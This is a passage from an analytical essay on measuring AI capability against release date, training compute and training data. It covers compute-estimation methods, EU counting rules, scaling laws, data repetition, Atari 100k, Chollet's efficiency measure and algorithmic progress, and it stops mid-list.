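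A larger test budget can also steepen a trend by date, as it did on AISI's cybersecurity tasks. If an evaluator raised the budget over the years, the trend would be steeper still, because older models would have been tested with smaller budgets. Release date can still predict scores well as long as spending, methods, data and test budgets keep changing together as they have. If one of them departs from its trend, forecasters need to know how much it had been contributing to the trend in scores.

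## Capability plotted against training compute

Plotting capability against training compute can separate models that appear side by side on a chart by release date. Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out a week apart in February 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 took 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 3.3 × 10²⁵, about a tenth as much. With compute on the horizontal axis, readers can see whether the larger training run came with a higher score.

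Release dates are public, but most developers of leading models keep their training compute secret. Outsiders have to estimate it and decide which computation to count toward the model's total.

### Two ways to estimate training compute

The first method is the formula C ≈ 6ND, which needs only the number of parameters (N) and the number of training tokens (D). D counts a token every time the model processes it, so 164 passes through the same 61 billion tokens give a D of about 10 trillion.

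The second method works from the hardware:

C = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the most operations a chip can perform per second. Utilisation is the share of that speed the chips achieve. It is well below 100% because the chips spend time waiting for data and for each other.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the example of a language model with one billion parameters, whose developer reported 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. An H100 can perform up to 989 trillion operations per second, and the Commission assumes 50% utilisation:

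C ≈ 370,000 × 3,600 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.5 ≈ 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP

The first method casts doubt on this result. With one billion parameters, 6ND reaches 6.6 × 10²³ only if the model processed about 110 trillion tokens, three times as many as any other language model in the guidelines' examples. Probably either the chips ran well below 50% utilisation or some of the hours went to other work.

Utilisation is often the least certain number in the calculation. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume 15–35% for pre-training on H800 chips, which have slower memory and connections than H100s. They assume 5–20% for reinforcement learning in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix. Utilisation is lower in reinforcement learning because the model spends much of the time generating text, which uses the chips less efficiently than training does. The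 peak speed also depends on the number format. Denain and Wu use 989 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers and 1,513 trillion for 8-bit numbers, so assuming the wrong format causes an error of a factor of about 1.5.

The European Commission expects developers to estimate their own training compute to within 30%. Outsiders can be much further off. For Hailuo 02, a video model from the Chinese company MiniMax, Denain and Wu's 90% interval for the cost of the training compute runs from $5 million to $51 million, though the interval is that wide partly because rental prices are uncertain.

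A twofold error in estimated training compute matters little on a chart that spans many powers of ten. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of notable models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, so a factor of two is less than six months of growth. The error matters more when comparing models trained with similar amounts of compute. Random errors in the estimates also make a fitted line shallower than the true relationship, because they spread the points horizontally without changing their scores.

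### Which computing to count

Every estimate of training compute should include pre-training, but reinforcement learning is harder to count because the model generates tokens as well as training on them. Generating a token takes about 2N operations, and training on it takes about 6N. If a model generates 4 trillion tokens of attempts and trains on a quarter of them, generation takes about 8N trillion operations and training takes about 6N trillion. Applying 6ND to the training tokens alone would miss more than half of the reinforcement learning compute.

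Developers also use models to write synthetic data, which is text for training other models or later versions of the same model. Distillation requires a teacher model, which also has to be trained. Developers usually run many experiments before the final training run, and some fail.

The European Commission had to decide which of these to count because the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", which brings extra obligations. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat the main cases as follows.

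| Kind of computing | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Anything that directly updates the model's parameters, such as pre-training and fine-tuning | Counted |
| Generating synthetic data that isn't public, including rejected samples | Counted |
| Training earlier models whose parameters go into the new one | Counted |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | Left out |
| Training the teacher in distillation | Left out |
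| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning | Left out |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | Left out |
| Testing the model | Left out |

The general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. For example, if a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute used to generate all 100 counts, because the developer needed them all to find the best 10. Compute spent on experiments doesn't count if the experiments help only through what people learn from them.

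Leaving out the teacher's compute fits this rule badly, since a student's abilities depend on the teacher's training. But if a developer distils ten students from one teacher, adding the teacher's full training compute to each would count the same run ten times.

How an analysis treats generated data can change even an industry-wide trend. DeepMind's Go programs AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero used most of their training compute to simulate the games they trained on. In a 2024 analysis, Epoch AI found that the training compute of the largest models had grown 4.2-fold a year since about 2018 with these two programs excluded, but 3.3-fold with them included.

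### The cost of everything before the final run

Most of the compute that companies buy for research and development doesn't go into the final training runs of the models they release. Denain and Wu estimated the share that does for three companies. For the Chinese companies, they took spending from stock-market listing documents and compared it with the estimated cost of training the models released about a quarter later.

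| Company | Spending on R&D compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

These are shares of money, not of FLOP. Experiments use chips less efficiently because jobs fail or wait in a queue, so the final runs' share of FLOP is probably higher than their share of money.

If final runs made up the same share of every company's development compute, switching to the total would move every point right by the same distance on a logarithmic axis, without changing the slope. The shares in the table differ, and if they also applied to FLOP, the switch would multiply OpenAI's compute by 10.4 and MiniMax's by 4.4.

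Denain and Wu considered whether companies behind the frontier need fewer experiments because they can learn from the leaders. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea, as does Anthropic's claim that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for distillation. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

### One distilled model in five places

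What counts as training compute matters a great deal for distilled models. In an invented example, a developer trains a student with 20 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, then applies some reinforcement learning. Part of the training text comes from a teacher with 500 billion parameters, which the developer had trained on 20 trillion tokens. The teacher generated 1.5 trillion tokens, most of which the developer discarded.

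| Computing counted | Added (FLOP) | Running total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Student's pre-training | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Student's reinforcement learning | 0.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Teacher's writing of synthetic data | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Experiments for the student | 12 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Teacher's training | 60 × 10²⁴ | 7.5 × 10²⁵ |

The student's score is the same in every row, but its compute value on the horizontal axis varies by a factor of more than 60. Under the Commission's rules, its training compute would count as 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the threshold of 10²⁵, although training the teacher alone took six times that threshold.

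A company that already owns the teacher and knows which recipe works could make another such student with about 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A company starting from nothing would need closer to the full 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A chart of how efficiently developers turn compute into capability should therefore include the teacher's compute, or at least mark distilled models, because otherwise they look like breakthroughs in training. Including the teacher's compute is often impossible, especially if the teacher belongs to a competitor that doesn't publish it.

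### Lines within a family, scatter between families

A model family is a set of models of different sizes trained by the same recipe, so within a family little changes except the scale. As compute grows, the model's errors in predicting text fall along a smooth curve. Benchmark scores usually follow an S-curve, which analysts can write as:

ln(p/(1 − p)) ≈ α + β log₁₀ C

Here p is the success rate and C is the training compute. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, and it rises by β with every tenfold increase in compute. A chart of percentages against log compute is an S-curve, which also looks nearly straight until scores approach 0% or 100%.

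Each family has its own α and β, because developers use different data, designs and post-training. In the next example, β is 2 for both families, but family B needs about a third of family A's compute to reach the same score.

| Training compute | Family A | Family B |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | 12% | 27% |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 50% | 73% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 88% | 95% |

Going from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP adds 38 points in family A and 22 in family B. If a chart contained only B's middle model and A's largest, the line between them would rise by 15 points, less than in either family. With A's middle model and B's largest, it would rise by 45 points, more than in either family. A line through a mixture of families can exaggerate or understate the benefit of compute, depending on which developers built the large models.

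This problem affects a slope that Epoch AI published early in 2025. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) pooled models from many developers and found that scores on the GPQA Diamond science questions rose by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute above 10²⁴ FLOP. Below 10²⁴ FLOP, most models did little better than guessing. On MATH Level 5, a set of difficult mathematics problems, scores rose by about 17 points per tenfold increase, with much more scatter. Newer models such as DeepSeek-R1 beat older ones trained with the same compute.

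The 12-point slope describes older models and leaves out some of the best of them, including OpenAI's o1, because they had no compute estimates. It still gives a rough sense of how much the counting rules matter. Counting the hypothetical student model's compute by the rule in the last row of its table, instead of the first, would raise its expected score by about 22 points.

### Observational scaling laws

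Researchers can learn how a particular ability grows with compute by training a family of models at many sizes, but few can afford to. Published families usually have only three to five sizes, which is too few for a reliable forecast. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) describes a way to combine many families without training any new models.

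They assumed that all language models share a few underlying capabilities, and that model families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into those capabilities. The method has three steps.

1. Ruan and colleagues collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on standard benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and other skills. They reduced these scores to a few weighted combinations by principal components analysis, the method Burnham later used on the ECI's data. The first combination is a kind of general average and explains nearly 80% of the variation. The second emphasizes mathematics and coding, and the third mainly programming. Together the three explain about 97%.

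2. They compared these capability measures with training compute, which they estimated with 6ND. Within each family, the first measure rose almost in a straight line with log compute, with an R² above 0.9.

3. They fitted an S-curve that relates the capability measures to success on a harder task, using only weaker models. To predict a stronger model's success on that task, they put its capability measures into the same curve.

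The two relationships are:

S ≈ θ log C + ν

ln(p/(1 − p)) ≈ βS + α

S is the model's capability, which in the full method is a list of numbers. θ and ν differ between families. β and α depend on the harder task but are the same for every family, which is why the method can use data from all the families at once.

Two weak models that score S = 1 and S = 2 on a single capability measure might succeed on 4.7% and 11.9% of some difficult tasks. Their log-odds of success are −3 and −2, so each unit of S adds 1. A stronger model with S = 5 should have log-odds of +1, or a success rate of 73%. A straight line through the two percentages would predict only about 33%.

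That prediction uses only the stronger model's scores on the simpler benchmarks, not its training compute, so the method also works for closed models. Ruan and colleagues report that it accurately predicted GPT-4's performance on two sets of agent tasks using only models weaker than GPT-3.5. They also found that some abilities that seem to appear suddenly in large models follow smooth S-curves, which they could predict from models smaller than the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. They could also predict how much models would gain from prompting techniques such as asking them to write out their reasoning.

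GPT-4 already existed when they ran this test, so it used held-out data and was not a forecast of an unknown model. However, they registered their fitted curves in advance so that others could check them against later models. The R² above 0.9 is weaker evidence than it seems, because a line through three or four steadily rising points usually fits well. Step 3 is the harder test because it has to work across model families.

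The method also lets an analyst compare compute more fairly, by picking one model family as a reference and calculating how much compute it would have needed to match another model's capability. If the reference family would have needed 10²⁵ FLOP and the other model used 10²⁴, the other model's recipe was ten times as efficient at that level of capability. This calculation still requires a trustworthy figure for the other model's compute.

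### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

In 2024, Epoch AI called compute the best available predictor of broad AI capabilities. OpenAI's main releases had closely tracked training compute, which grew roughly 100-fold with each numbered generation. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training to continue this pattern.

GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 was trained with 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. GPT-5 was still better at many useful tasks, such as coding and search. On a chart of capability against training compute, the line from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 therefore runs up and to the left.

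Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the decrease to reinforcement learning for reasoning. Developers had typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. The new techniques let them reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model that would have needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training now needs only $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. The factor of ten is a rough estimate that depends on the benchmark.

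OpenAI could have applied the same techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, because experiments on larger models are slower and more expensive, and competitors were already ahead in coding.

GPT-4.5 doesn't show that pre-training had stopped working. The blog post *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, by tmychow, estimates how scores rise with pre-training compute, using eight Llama 3 models of 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, all released by Meta within eight months. GPT-4.5, with about ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute, did as well as that trend predicted or better. The prediction assumes that OpenAI's models gain as much from a tenfold increase as Meta's do. If they do, GPT-4.5 improved as much as its extra compute should have allowed, and GPT-5 overtook it by some means other than more pre-training compute.

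The order of the two models may also depend on which compute is counted. Epoch AI's estimate covers only the final training run. Epoch AI thinks developing GPT-5, including experiments, probably took more total compute than developing GPT-4.5, since estimates of OpenAI's yearly spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. If so, GPT-5 would be to the right of GPT-4.5 on a chart of development compute, and the apparent reversal would disappear.

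### What the axis now leaves out

Outside OpenAI, too, the largest models were not always the best. Epoch AI noted in September 2025 that most of the leading models of the previous two and a half years had used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, while the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fivefold a year. Some very large models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, didn't clearly beat smaller competitors.

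*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, also concludes that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened. It cites reasoning at the time of use, synthetic data, and training methods in which models learn from their own attempts. Frequent updates add to the difficulty, because it isn't always clear whether a release is a new model, whose compute count should start again, or a modified old one.

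Training compute excludes the compute spent when a model is used, so a model tested at several levels of reasoning effort, as GPT-6 Astra was on ARC-AGI-3, appears as a vertical column of points.

Reinforcement learning's share of training compute may not keep growing as fast as it did. Epoch AI cites an estimate that reinforcement learning compute was increasing tenfold every four months, starting from about 1% of the pre-training budget. After eight months at that pace, it would equal the pre-training budget, and any further increase would require much larger training budgets. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5.

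That forecast is hard to check. In November 2026, the latest model in Epoch AI's table of training-compute estimates for notable models was still Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, and the table didn't include GPT-5. Outsiders can't use either estimation method without the number of parameters and tokens, or the chip-hours. A company's total computing capacity is a poor substitute, because final training runs use a small and variable share of it.

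Leaving out models whose compute is unknown also biases the chart. Developers of open models often publish enough to calculate their compute, while closed frontier models are the most likely to have gained from undisclosed post-training. A line may fit the models with known compute closely partly because the models that would have fallen far from it are missing.

Erben and colleagues still consider training compute the best available way to identify potentially powerful models before release, since a developer can estimate it before training begins. They recommend using thresholds to select the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer scrutiny rather than to track a fixed level of capability over the years. Regulators are better placed than the public to use this measure. The AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission when a model passes the threshold, so developers have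 to estimate its training compute even if they never publish the figure.

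## Capability plotted against training data

A chart of capability against training data shows how much systems learn from a given amount of material. This matters more as text becomes scarcer relative to compute. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha et al., 2025) cites estimates that each year the stock of web text grows by 3% while pre-training compute grows fourfold.

### What to count

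The total number of training tokens, D, includes repeats, while the number of unique tokens, U, counts each piece of text once. Dividing D by U gives the average number of passes over the text, or epochs.

A model may be trained on some sources more than once and on only part of others. Hoffmann and colleagues report that Chinchilla was trained on Wikipedia 3.4 times over and on its main collection of web pages 1.24 times, but on only 13% of the computer code in its dataset. Roughly 9% of its 1.4 trillion training tokens were therefore repeats. The full dataset also held about a trillion tokens that were never used, so we can't tell what a model was trained on from the size of the developer's dataset.

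A program that learns by acting, such as by playing a game, gets its data in steps. Each step is one action and what the program observes afterwards. There is no sensible way to convert steps into tokens.

### The Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann and colleagues summarized more than 400 training runs in a formula for pre-training loss:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

The loss L is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. E is the loss of a perfect predictor, which is above zero because nobody can fully predict what people will write. The second term is the extra loss from a limited number of parameters, N, and the third is the extra loss from limited data.

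The constants they published were off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of a chart in the original paper and fitted the formula again:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding the published exponents made the errors worse. The old constants implied that developers should use about 70 training tokens per parameter, while the new ones imply about 20, which agrees with Hoffmann and colleagues' other two methods and with Chinchilla itself. Some of the constants are still uncertain (B has a standard error of 1,293), but *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested the 20-to-1 advice against various changes to the original analysis and confirmed it.

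With the corrected constants, we can see where Chinchilla's advantage over Gopher came from.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Training compute (6ND) | 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Extra loss from limited size | 0.050 | 0.081 |
| Extra loss from limited data | 0.132 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss | 2.000 | 1.974 |

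Chinchilla has a quarter of Gopher's parameters, which raises its predicted loss by 0.031, but it was trained on over four times as much text, which lowers the loss by 0.057. Chinchilla's slightly higher compute explains little of the difference in loss between the two models. If Gopher had been trained on 350 billion tokens, which would have made the compute equal, its predicted loss would still be 1.992.

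The difference in loss raises the typical probability of the correct next token only from about 13.5% to 13.9%, but the gap on benchmarks was large. Besides its lead on MMLU, Chinchilla scored 65.1% on BIG-bench, a large collection of varied tasks, compared with Gopher's 54.4%. Hoffmann and colleagues put more weight on these benchmarks than on tests of text prediction, because a training set with four times as much text is more likely to include the test passages.

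The formula also suggests that a developer with only 300 billion tokens, less than a quarter of Chinchilla's training data, could match Chinchilla's predicted loss with a model of about 2.2 trillion parameters. Training it would take nearly seven times Chinchilla's compute. This is a long extrapolation, because the largest model used to fit the formula had about 16 billion parameters.

### Why data and compute rise together

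If every developer follows the 20-to-1 rule, then N = D/20, and C = 6ND becomes:

C = 0.3D²

When each model is trained on the compute-optimal amount of data, ten times the data comes with about a hundred times the compute. In Hoffmann and colleagues' projections, the optimal model with 1 billion parameters needs 20 billion tokens and 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and the one with 10 billion needs 205 billion tokens and 1.2 × 10²² FLOP. A chart of such models' scores against data looks the same as a chart against compute, with different numbers on the horizontal axis, so no statistical method can determine from it which of the two raised the scores.

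Several large models that came before Chinchilla were trained on nearly the same amount of data. GPT-3, Jurassic-1 and Gopher each used 300 billion tokens and MT-NLG used 270 billion, while their sizes ranged from 175 billion to 530 billion parameters. They form a nearly vertical column when capability is plotted against training data, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of data.

Some developers now train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because small models are cheaper to run. Kim and colleagues mention ratios of around 2,000. In these models, the amount of data no longer tracks compute, but the models also tend to be newer, with better-filtered text and better training methods, so separating the effect of data takes an experiment.

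### What repeated text is worth

In a data-matched test, every competitor trains on the same fixed body of text and can't use anything that carries information from other text, such as a model somebody has already trained. Competitors choose their own model size, number of passes over the text and compute, and the organizers evaluate all the results in the same way. If the organizers limited compute, a competitor could lose because it ran out of compute before learning all it could from the text.

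The simplest way to use more compute on a fixed set of text is to train on it again. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained over 400 models to measure how much this helps. A model with 8.7 billion parameters, trained four times over on 44 billion tokens, had a loss only 0.5% higher than a model of the same size trained once on 178 billion unique tokens.

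They expressed the value of repeats as the amount of fresh text that would have had the same effect, D′:

D′ = U + 15U(1 − e^(−(R − 1)/15))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes, and 15 is a constant they estimated from their results. For a body of 100 billion tokens, the formula gives:

| Passes | Tokens processed | Equivalent fresh tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 billion | 100 billion |
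| 4 | 400 billion | 372 billion |
| 16 | 1.6 trillion | 1.05 trillion |
| 60 | 6 trillion | 1.57 trillion |

Training a model on the same text four times improves it nearly as much as training it once on four times as much text. The benefit of further passes falls quickly after about 16, and no number of passes improves the model more than 1.6 trillion tokens of new text would.

An extra pass over the same text can do harm, which this formula doesn't allow for. A model that rereads the same text too often memorizes it and gets worse at predicting anything else. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) compared repeated runs with single passes over the same text, and about a quarter of the repeated runs did worse than the single pass.

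In one study, a token in a second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half after about four to ten passes, and this took more passes for models that processed more tokens per parameter. Repetition helped larger models less. Four passes over 1 billion tokens were worth about 3.4 billion fresh tokens for a model with 59 million parameters, but only about 2.8 billion for one with 1 billion parameters.

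The order of the training data also matters. With the same number of passes over the data, models did worse when they were trained on one section several times before moving on to the next. Two models trained on the same number of total and unique tokens can therefore have learned different amounts.

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, agree with Chai and Xiong that the value of repeating data depends on model size and on tokens per parameter. But they find that this value falls as tokens per parameter increase, while Chai and Xiong find that it rises. Chai and Xiong's result seems more trustworthy because they read the values off measured losses. Qin and colleagues inferred theirs from a fitted formula, and where the loss curve is nearly flat, a tiny error in loss becomes a large error in the equivalent amount of data.

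### Getting more from the same text

Kim and colleagues asked how good a model could get on 200 million tokens with unlimited compute. With standard methods, adding parameters or passes over the data eventually made the loss worse. They then raised weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero and discourages memorization, to as much as 30 times its usual value. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, a technique called ensembling.

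The gain was measured as data efficiency. This is the amount of text the standard recipe would need to match the new recipe's loss, divided by the amount the new recipe used.

| Recipe | Reached in an experiment | Estimated limit |
|---|---|---|
| One model with tuned weight decay | 2.09 | 2.29 |
| Ensemble of models | 3.75 | 5.17 |

The standard recipe would therefore need about 750 million tokens to match Kim and colleagues' best ensemble of five models. The often-quoted figure of 5.17 is for infinitely many models of infinite size, and they extrapolated it from only four model sizes and at most five models per ensemble.

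The reported gain in data efficiency is 17.5-fold when an existing model continues its training on mathematics. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three benchmarks, compared with 39.2% for a single model trained on 73 billion tokens. However, the single model used another team's default settings. Better settings, mainly a smaller batch size, had already raised the score of a model trained on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%. With better settings, the single model might have needed far fewer than 73 billion tokens, so the true gain is probably smaller. The ensemble also takes eight times as much compute to run.

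A contest called Slowrun takes the same approach. According to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), it fixes a sample of 100 million tokens of web text and leaves compute essentially unlimited. In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) claim a data efficiency of 12.9 for their method in this setting. Most of the paper's authors work for Q Labs, the company behind the contest.

The method saves a copy of the model at regular intervals during training, trains each new copy partly to imitate the one before it, and combines the copies' predictions. The 12.9 figure is relative to the contest's basic recipe. An ordinary ensemble of eight models already reached about 10, and the new method reached about 12 with the same number of passes, so the new method accounts for only a small part of the total. It also uses some extra text that none of the copies trained on to set each copy's weight, and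 a strict count of data would include that text.

On three question-answering benchmarks, Mandal and colleagues report an average data efficiency of 16, compared with 12.2 for the ordinary ensemble. These figures correspond to scores of 66.0% and 64.4%, and each benchmark has a standard error of about 1 point. On one benchmark, a longer run of the method did worse than a shorter one. Score differences this small could easily be noise, even though they look large when converted to multiples of data.

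BabyLM, an annual challenge, bases its data limits on the amount of language a child might hear. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced this year's round, with tracks for models trained on under 10 million or under 100 million words. Chinchilla was trained on about 10,000 times as many words as the larger limit. The standard tracks allow up to ten passes over the data and any amount of compute (*Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, 2026). Slowrun entries with dozens of passes would exceed the pass limit, so results from the two contests aren't comparable.

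BabyLM has also had a track in which a small model learns by interacting with a larger one, as *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) describes. The small model can learn things the larger one learned from far more text, so the number of words in its own training data understates the data behind its capability.

### Two hours of Atari

In reinforcement learning, the system's own actions determine what data it gets. In a game, for example, a better player reaches later levels and sees things a weaker one never will. Researchers can therefore give two systems the same number of steps, but not the same data.

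*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (Kaiser et al., 2019) introduced the best-known rule of this kind, Atari 100k. A program gets 100,000 steps to learn each of 26 Atari games. Each step lasts four frames and the games run at 60 frames a second, so this is about 1 hour 51 minutes of play. Programs had commonly trained for 200 million frames per game, or about 39 days of non-stop play.

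Researchers report scores on a scale where random play gets 0% and a professional games tester with about two hours' practice gets 100%.

| Program | Year | Median game | Average over games |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPLe | 2019 | 14% | 44% |
| SPR | 2020 | 42% | 70% |
| EfficientZero | 2021 | 109% | 194% |
| BBF | 2023 | 92% | 225% |

SimPLe is Kaiser and colleagues' own program. EfficientZero, which learns a model of each game and uses it to plan ahead, was the first to pass the human tester on the median game. The averages are higher than the medians because programs beat the tester by huge margins in a few games. The ranking also depends on which measure is used, since BBF has a higher average than EfficientZero but a lower median.

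The rule limits only the steps in the real game. A program can replay each recorded step many times, practise in its own simulation and use as large a network as its developers like. BBF got much of its improvement from a larger network and more training on each step. Developers can also tune their program on the same 26 games over hundreds of runs, because only the steps in the final run count. Some of the progress since 2019 may therefore come from fitting the methods to these games.

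### Chollet's case for measuring efficiency

Chollet, the ARC Prize co-founder, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence. A developer can buy almost any level of skill at a fixed task by building in knowledge of it or by training on enough examples. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 beat the world champions in 2019, after the equivalent of about 45,000 years of play. Chollet proposed judging a system by how efficiently it acquires new skills. Leaving out the technical details, his measure is an average over many tasks of:

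(skill reached × how far the task differs from earlier experience) ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

If two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same level at a new game, one after two hours and the other after 900, the first is more intelligent by this measure.

One objection to judging models by how much data they needed is that users mostly care about skill. If a model gives good legal advice, a client has little reason to care that it was trained on far more text than any lawyer reads, especially since the developer pays for the training once and can then run millions of copies. Chollet could accept this and still say that efficiency matters for tasks nobody has prepared the system for. I think this is the right way to separate the question of skill from the question of efficiency.

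Working out what belongs in the denominator is much harder. Chollet defines the quantities in terms of the shortest program that could solve a task, and there is no general way to calculate that. Even a rough count of what a person brings to a task is difficult, because an adult who sits down to an Atari game already knows that ladders are for climbing and that falling is usually bad. To test how much such knowledge helps, Dubey and colleagues redrew a simple game so that its objects no longer looked familiar (*Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, 2018). The time people needed to finish it rose from about 2 minutes to over 20.

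A 20-year-old has been awake for more than 100,000 hours, so counting only two hours of practice understates the experience a person brings to a task. The human genome can hold at most about 750 megabytes of information, much less than the text a language model reads, but evolution took an enormous number of lives to produce it. Whether to count those lives as experience is a similar question to whether to count a developer's failed experiments.

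To make the comparison fairer, Chollet uses puzzles that need only basic knowledge all people share, such as counting and the idea that objects persist. This still doesn't settle how much each test-taker knew beforehand. ARC-AGI-3, for instance, counts the actions a model takes in a new game, but not the text it read in training.

### Why the data axis rarely works for frontier systems

Developers of the leading models seldom publish how many tokens they trained on, and almost never how many were unique. Even a published total would be hard to interpret, because tokens differ in value. Muennighoff and colleagues found that adding Python code to English text could double the effective amount of data, even when they tested the models only on English. Besiroglu and colleagues cite evidence that developers should use fewer tokens per parameter when the text is better. A lower token count may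 therefore reflect more careful data selection.

Reinforcement learning makes the token total even less informative. A model may write thousands of tokens attempting a maths problem and receive only a mark of right or wrong. Those tokens add as much to the total as a textbook chapter of the same length, although the mark is the only new information from outside the model.

Synthetic data causes the opposite error. Kim and colleagues lowered a small model's loss from 3.57 to 3.36 by adding text generated by an ensemble of eight models to their 200 million training tokens. The ensemble had been trained on the same 200 million tokens, so 200 million is still a fair count of the data behind the small model. If the text had come from a model trained on 20 trillion tokens, that count would have been far too low. To compare frontier systems by data, outsiders would need to know how much unique human-written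 text was used to train each model and every model that generated text for it.

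## Separating larger scale from better methods

On Ho and colleagues' capability scale, the frontier has risen by about 0.55 units a year. Developers achieved this by training with more compute and by using better methods, such as new model designs, better-filtered text and better training algorithms. Anyone who expects spending on compute to slow down needs to know how much each contributed.

Researchers measure the contribution of methods as algorithmic progress, the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If reaching a score took 10²⁴ FLOP in one year and 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP in the next, methods became four times as efficient. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a reference year. A developer with ten times the training compute of the reference year and methods four times as efficient has 40 times the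 effective compute.

### Retraining to a fixed score

The most direct test is to train old and new designs to the same score and count the operations each one needed. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, used AlexNet as the baseline, a 2012 image-recognition program that started the wave of interest in neural networks. They trained later designs from scratch until each matched AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs.

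EfficientNet, a 2019 design, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. It made 22 times fewer passes over the training images, and each pass took half as many operations. The compute needed halved about every 16 months, faster than computer chips improved over the same period.

The result is sensitive to small choices. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. Hernandez and Brown also changed how quickly the training algorithm reduced the size of its adjustments, which often made the newer designs look two to four times more efficient but hardly changed their final accuracy.

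Retraining an old program probably understates progress, because the modern copy benefits from improvements the original developers didn't have. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) makes this criticism and estimates statistically that better algorithms alone doubled effective compute for image recognition every nine months. That is about 2.5-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold in the retraining test.

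A retraining test also starts too late to measure the progress that first made a capability possible. For example, nobody knows how much compute the methods of 2010 would have needed to match AlexNet.

Hernandez and Brown estimated that the effective compute of the largest training runs grew 7.5 million-fold between 2012 and 2018, because the runs used 300,000 times more compute and methods became 25 times as efficient. They called this estimate speculative because it applies an efficiency gain measured on a small image program to much larger systems of other kinds. In machine translation, for example, they found a larger gain, 61-fold in only three years.

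### Estimating progress from published scores

Retraining an old language model until it matched a current one would be far too expensive, so researchers estimate the gain from the scores and training compute of existing models. Ho and colleagues use this formula:

C = k ln F + b

C is a model's capability, estimated from its scores on many benchmarks, and F is its training compute. k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb, a developer can reach the same capability with e^(Δb/k) times less compute.

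Ho and colleagues estimated the yearly gain in two steps.

1. They estimated k within three families of four Meta models each, LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, because models in a family differ mainly in compute. The average k was 0.168, which means that ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 units of capability.
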